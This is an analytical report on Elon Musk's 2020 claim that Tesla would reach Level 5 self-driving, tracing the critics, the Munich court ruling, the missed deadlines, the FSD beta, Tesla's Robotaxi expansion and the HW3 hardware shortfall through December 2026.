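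Others questioned the goal itself. *Long road ahead for fully self-driving cars, despite Tesla claim* (2020), an AFP story published by Inquirer, quoted Ed Niedermeyer of the industry education group PAVE, who said companies avoided talking about Level 5 because it meant "drinking from the firehose of randomness", and that PAVE's members were concentrating on Level 4. Raj Rajkumar, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected the claim was meant to bring in more revenue from Tesla's driver assistance. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, had called Level 5 "a bit of a myth" in June 2019, but Ruffo (2020), in *Specialists Say Tesla Is Further Away From Level 5 FSD*, counted him among the experts responding to the Shanghai remarks.

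The software engineer Ben Dickson made the fullest technical case against Musk's claim in The Next Web's *Why Elon Musk is wrong about Level 5 self-driving cars* (2020). Dickson argued that neural networks can handle situations similar to their training examples but cannot extrapolate to truly new ones. A person who meets an elephant in the road for the first time knows to go round it, because people understand causes and can guess what others will do. On this view, more data would never be enough, because cars would always encounter situations it didn't cover.

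Dickson also gave the case for Musk. AI methods that use more data and computing power have tended to work best, and some neuroscientists think the brain itself works by filling the gaps between past experiences. If so, Tesla's enormous fleet might eventually supply enough examples. The dispute was therefore about whether "no fundamental challenges" was true of the software, and nobody could settle that in 2020 by listing successes or crashes. Dickson also noted that Musk's wording left many loopholes.

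42how's *Why can't Tesla achieve L5 autonomous driving?*, a Chinese analysis from August 2020, reached the same conclusion, but it is weak independent support because much of its technical argument follows Dickson's almost point by point. It added a distinction between a prototype and a product. 42how thought Tesla would probably finish the "basic functions" that year, but said any leading carmaker could build a car without a steering wheel and run it on a test track. It accused many media outlets of taking Musk out of context and exaggerating what he had promised.

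### The supporters' reply

Teslarati's *Experts’ dismissal of Tesla’s Full Self Driving push* conceded that Musk had missed targets but argued that critics were ignoring Tesla's advantage in real-world data. It cited the investor Cathie Wood on the value of that data for training neural networks, and the programmer George Hotz, who expected Tesla to become the Apple of self-driving cars. It also noted that people had once thought landing SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket was impossible. With a rewrite of Autopilot on the way, Teslarati thought Musk might be "pretty accurate" this time about features and timing.

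The argument about data was somewhat persuasive, and even Dickson thought that if any company could solve the problem this way, it was probably Tesla. The rocket comparison is weaker because, although it shows that experts have underestimated Musk before, it isn't evidence about whether cameras and neural networks can handle rare driving situations.

Musk gave a longer timescale in an Automotive News interview of 1 August, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2020). He said that in ten years "probably all cars or almost all cars" would be fully autonomous, and admitted that he sometimes expected the industry to move faster than it did. The two forecasts are consistent, because replacing the world's cars takes much longer than finishing the software.

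### The Munich ruling

Five days after the conference opened, a Munich court ruled that Tesla had misled German customers. The Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-funded body that polices unfair competition, had sued Tesla's German subsidiary. Spirit Legal's *Palo Alto, we have a problem* gives the case number as 33 O 14041/19, so the case dated from 2019 and the ruling was not a response to Musk's remarks.

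The court banned the phrases "full potential for autonomous driving" and "Autopilot inclusive" from Tesla's German advertising (Reuters, 2020). The judges thought an average buyer might conclude that the car could drive without a human and that this was legal in Germany. Matussek (2020) reported in *Tesla can't use Autopilot ads in Germany, court says* that they also objected to Tesla advertising that its cars would navigate cities by themselves by the end of 2019.

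Several outlets reported the ruling and the remarks together. Reuters ended its story on the ruling with Musk's Level 5 claim, as did *German court bans Tesla self-driving car adverts* (2020) from DW, Germany's international broadcaster. Automotive News mentioned the ruling in its article on the experts. The pairing was fair because the court objected that buyers would mistake driver assistance for a self-driving car, and critics feared that Musk's forecast would encourage the same mistake. However, the court ruled only on Tesla's advertisements and did not decide whether the company could reach Level 5.

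Munich's higher regional court overturned the ban on appeal. Teslarati dated the decision to October and said it had become public only much later. CleanTechnica's *German Court Overrules “Tesla Autopilot” Marketing Ban* (2022) described the reversal as reportedly final, which left Tesla free to use the name Autopilot in its German marketing.

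## What became of the Level 5 forecast

Musk told the Shanghai audience that the basic functionality for Level 5 would be complete "this year", but he had first promised much the same for 2019 and missed that date.

### The 2019 deadlines

In February 2019 Musk appeared on a podcast by ARK Invest, an investment firm that held Tesla shares. He said that before the end of the year a Tesla would be able to find its owner in a car park and drive them to their destination without intervention. He added, "That is not a question mark" (Fortune, 2019). CleanTechnica also printed his next remark, a warning that people sometimes took this to mean the car would work perfectly unsupervised.

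Two months later, at an investor event, he divided the work into three steps, which Ars Technica quoted. The software would first be "feature complete", then good enough, in Tesla's own view, that the person in the car didn't need to pay attention, and finally reliable enough to convince regulators. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), he expected the first step in 2019, the second around the second quarter of 2020, and the third towards the end of that year, at least in some places. He also predicted "more than one million robotaxis on the road" within about a year, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

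Tesla missed the first date. On a January 2020 earnings call, excerpted in Eschaton's blog post *ROBOTAXIS* (2020), Musk said the company had got "pretty close" and might be feature-complete "in a few months". He explained that the term meant only that the car had "some chance" of getting from home to work without an intervention.

Musk probably used "basic functionality" to mean this first step. If so, he was still promising it in July 2020, after the date he had set for the second step.

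### The forecast at the end of 2020

In October 2020 Tesla released a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, the FSD beta, to a few dozen owners. Its main new feature, City Streets, steered the car along ordinary roads and through junctions. Electrek's *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* argued that this was what Musk had meant by feature-complete, although the driver remained responsible.

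By Musk's January definition, the weak reading of the forecast came true two months early, because a car with the beta had some chance of driving to work by itself. But that is a very low standard, and the software still had large gaps. In November 2020 Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates self-driving cars in the state, that the beta could not recognise or respond to a long list of things. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that they included road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. A lawyer writing to a regulator has reason to be cautious, and "not capable" may have meant "not reliably capable". Taken literally, though, the list contradicts even the claim that every driving function existed in some form.

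The forecast was false if it meant that the car would be able to drive without a human by December. DMV officials who watched a demonstration that November found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving", according to Hawkins in *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos*. In December Tesla wrote that it expected the final release of City Streets to work much like the beta and to remain at Level 2. On 28 December, three days before Musk's deadline, Tesla's lawyer Eric Williams again described FSD as Level 2 in an email that Autoblog (2021) quoted.

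Tesla had a motive for classifying the beta as Level 2, because California requires permits for anything at Level 3 or above. JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021) argued that the beta was an unfinished Level 4 system and its owners were unlicensed test drivers, because Tesla advertised FSD as designed to make whole trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. Stanford CIS (2021), a centre for internet law, accepted the Level 2 classification but called the product's name "very misleading". The classification matters for permits, but the beta fell short of the Level 5 forecast either way, since an unfinished Level 4 system that needs a test driver still can't drive without a human.

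The best evidence of what Tesla's staff thought is a memo that the California DMV (2021) released under a public records request. It records a call on 9 March 2021 between DMV officials and four Tesla representatives. The officials asked one of the representatives, CJ Moore, for an engineer's view of Musk's claims about Level 5 by the end of that year. The official taking notes wrote, "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ". The pilot then had 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees, and they had covered just over 153,000 miles with City Streets.

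Moore's reason was that higher levels would need about one or two million miles per driver interaction. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, cars would have to drive about 3 million miles without an interaction to show even the lower figure with 95% confidence, roughly 20 times the distance the whole pilot had driven.

The Tesla team also told the officials that Musk arrived at his dates by extrapolating from the rate at which the software was improving, but they couldn't say whether that rate would be enough. Extrapolation is risky here because early fixes deal with common problems and leave the rare ones. Musk kept extrapolating anyway, and in December 2020, with the first deadline about to pass, he said he was "extremely confident" of Level 5 by the end of 2021.

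### From the beta to Robotaxi

Tesla expanded the beta over the next two years. By the end of September 2022, about 160,000 drivers in North America had access, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims*. They still had to supervise the car. Tesla later renamed the software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The dispute with California continued after the change. On 16 December 2025 the state ruled that Tesla had broken the law by using the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the cars could not drive autonomously when Tesla began the advertisements in May 2021, and "cannot now", five years after the date Musk had given in Shanghai.

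By then Tesla was also running a separate service, Robotaxi, which opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Musk had insisted since January that it would have no safety drivers. Fortune pointed out before the launch that this would be a leap from Level 2 to Level 4. Tesla instead started with 10 to 12 Model Ys and put a safety monitor in each. It began removing the monitors in January 2026, but slowly. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without them.

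Ars Technica wrote in March 2021 that Google's prototypes could handle most road conditions by about 2015, roughly as well as Tesla's beta could in 2021, and that Google then needed another five years to run cars without drivers in one limited area. Tesla took slightly longer to make the same transition, from October 2020 to January 2026.

Once the monitors started to leave, the driverless mileage grew quickly. It rose from 380,000 miles in late July 2026 to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and nearly 2 million by 21 October. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but didn't make clear whether this included miles with safety staff in the car (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). It probably did, because otherwise the fleet would have driven 8 million driverless miles in six weeks,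 after about 1 million in the seven weeks before.

### Where the cars can go

*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the service covered six US metropolitan areas in October. Other reports seem to give different numbers because they count different things. In the San Francisco Bay Area, for instance, every car still has a safety driver, so a count of driverless cities should leave it out. The Cybercab, Tesla's new two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, operated only in Austin and Dallas at the start of December and was due in Miami on the 10th. Some reports therefore treated Miami as a new city, but Tesla had published a map of its Robotaxi area there by early July. Orlando and Tampa followed later that month.

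Most of these areas cover only a small part of their cities. Lambert reported that the cars use low-speed routes, mostly stay off highways and avoid districts that are harder to drive in. Tesla is expanding some of the areas, and in December it was adding Round Rock and Cedar Park, two of Austin's northern suburbs.

The driverless cars are at Level 4, because they don't need a person ready to take over but work only within limits Tesla has set. In 2020, Missy Cummings doubted that Tesla would reach Level 4. It has done so largely by avoiding the highways and difficult districts that a Level 5 car would have to handle.

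*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo, which has worked this way for years, had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026 and in October was still driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla nationally.

Tesla's Robotaxi service does not operate in China. In February 2025, the company began offering Chinese owners a form of automated driving on city streets, but the driver has to supervise it.

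### Is Tesla's approach working?

The best argument for Tesla is how quickly it has expanded. Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla announced the same total about 18 months after launching its service. This comparison somewhat favors Tesla, since Waymo started when the technology was far less developed and Tesla's total may include supervised miles. For one week in October, Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's. According to the crowd-sourced site Robotaxi Tracker, which Kothari cited, Tesla now has more than 1,300 vehicles in the service.

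Waymo thinks Tesla was wrong to try to develop driver assistance into full self-driving. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo called this idea a "false summit" in August 2026. An older form of the objection is that if a car drives perfectly for 1,000 miles and then makes a serious mistake, its driver may well have stopped paying attention. Google considered selling a driver-assistance system and decided against it for this reason. Robotaxi partly answers Waymo, because a company that started with driver assistance now runs cars with nobody at the wheel. But it doesn't show that the same software can work without a driver in the millions of cars Tesla has sold, which go wherever their owners want.

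Tesla also cites its own safety figures, in which cars using supervised FSD travel much further between crashes than the average American car. These figures are weak evidence about the software alone because, as in 2020, attentive drivers help prevent crashes, and the average includes older cars without modern safety equipment.

Robotaxi's driverless miles are better evidence, but there are too few of them to settle the matter. At the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about a 90% chance of covering 10 million miles without a death. The same result from Tesla's cars would therefore be very weak evidence that they kill fewer people. Crashes are more informative because they are more common. Human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes in 10 million miles. For a fair comparison, Tesla would have to separate the driverless miles from the rest and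 count crashes the same way they are counted for human drivers.

### "The hardware that is in Tesla today"

Musk also claimed in Shanghai that Tesla could reach Level 5 by improving the software alone. He had made the same claim in April 2019, when he said that "all Teslas being produced right now" had the necessary technology, according to Fortune (2019). The claim helped sell the Full Self-Driving option, which cost $10,000 in March 2021 and $12,000 by January 2022.

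Musk withdrew the forecast in stages. In January 2025 he told investors that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 (HW3) computers of customers who had bought FSD. *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that in April 2026 he acknowledged HW3 could not run FSD without supervision. That month Tesla announced a plan to refit the cars. By October owners were still waiting for details, and a question about the upgrades was among the five most popular that shareholders submitted for Tesla's earnings call. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company skipped it.

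At the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, an owner asked about HW3's memory. Musk said HW3 had only about an eighth of the effective memory bandwidth of its replacement, AI4, when the design should have given it a third. He blamed an outside supplier's component in the chip's network controller and said it was like a hardware bug. He didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem. About 4 million cars, built from roughly 2019 to 2023, have HW3.

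Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. A large neural network consists of a great many numbers, which the processor has to fetch from memory before it can use them. If they arrive too slowly, the processor sits idle.

Tesla's published bandwidth figures were 68 gigabytes a second for an HW3 chip and 224 for AI4. An eighth of 224 is 28, so IT之家 calculated that HW3 delivers about 40% of the advertised bandwidth. If the car made 30 decisions a second, for example, HW3 could read less than 1 gigabyte for each at 28 gigabytes a second, compared with about 7.5 on AI4. This limits the size of the network HW3 can use.

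This weakens the only support Musk gave in 2020 for the hardware claim, that Tesla wasn't yet using all of the computer's capacity. Spare processing power is of little use if the chip can't get data fast enough. But the fault may not be the only reason HW3 fell short. Tesla had previously said that self-driving needed more computing than it had expected, and a faultless HW3 would still have had a third of AI4's bandwidth. Customers' AI4 cars need supervision too, so there is no evidence that HW3 would have been sufficient even if the chip had worked as designed.

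HW3 owners are to get FSD v14 Lite, a reduced version of the current software that they must supervise. Schock (2026), in *Tesla HW3*, concluded that the refit announced in April had practically been ruled out. According to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), Musk also said that FSD buyers who change to a new car might get a discount or be able to transfer their FSD package to it. Either offer would require a customer to buy another car to get what Musk had said would come as a software update.

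### The promises for 2027

| When Tesla made the promise | What it promised | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Feature-complete self-driving | End of 2019 | Missed; limited beta in October 2020 |
| April 2019 | Cars that need no attention from the driver | Around the second quarter of 2020 | Missed; customers must still supervise |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | About a year later | Missed; about 1,300 in service |
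| July 2020 | "Basic functionality" for Level 5 | End of 2020 | Met only on the loosest reading |
| December 2020 | Level 5 | End of 2021 | Missed |
| October 2026 | Unsupervised customer cars in Robotaxi areas | Second quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised software that works worldwide | During 2027 | Not yet due |

The October 2026 promise came from Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI. Shareholders had asked when to expect unsupervised FSD in customers' cars. Elluswamy said the second quarter of 2027, but described a system in which owners would add their cars to the fleet Tesla manages. These cars would drive themselves only where Robotaxi already operates. This is much narrower than what Musk described in Shanghai, and more believable, because Tesla would be extending an existing service.

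Musk was far more ambitious at the December shareholder meeting. He said he would be "shocked" if the software didn't work everywhere in the world in 2027, though its availability would depend on regulators, the Austrian news agency APA reported (*Tesla*, trend.at, 2026). He put his confidence at 99%, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026).

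Like the 2020 forecast, this one is about what the software can do and gives no date for regulatory approval. But it is harder to explain away than "basic functionality", because software that works unsupervised everywhere on Earth would have to be at or very near Level 5, and a supervised beta clearly would not qualify. Musk also has a large financial interest in Robotaxi's growth, as his pay package of up to $1 trillion includes a target of a million robotaxis in operation.

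Nine EU countries had approved FSD by the third quarter of 2026, and it had more than 100,000 customers there, all of whom had to supervise it. When a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, Musk said Tesla had been "a little bit slow" to sell it because it has no controls, so an owner can't take over when the car reaches the edge of its permitted area.
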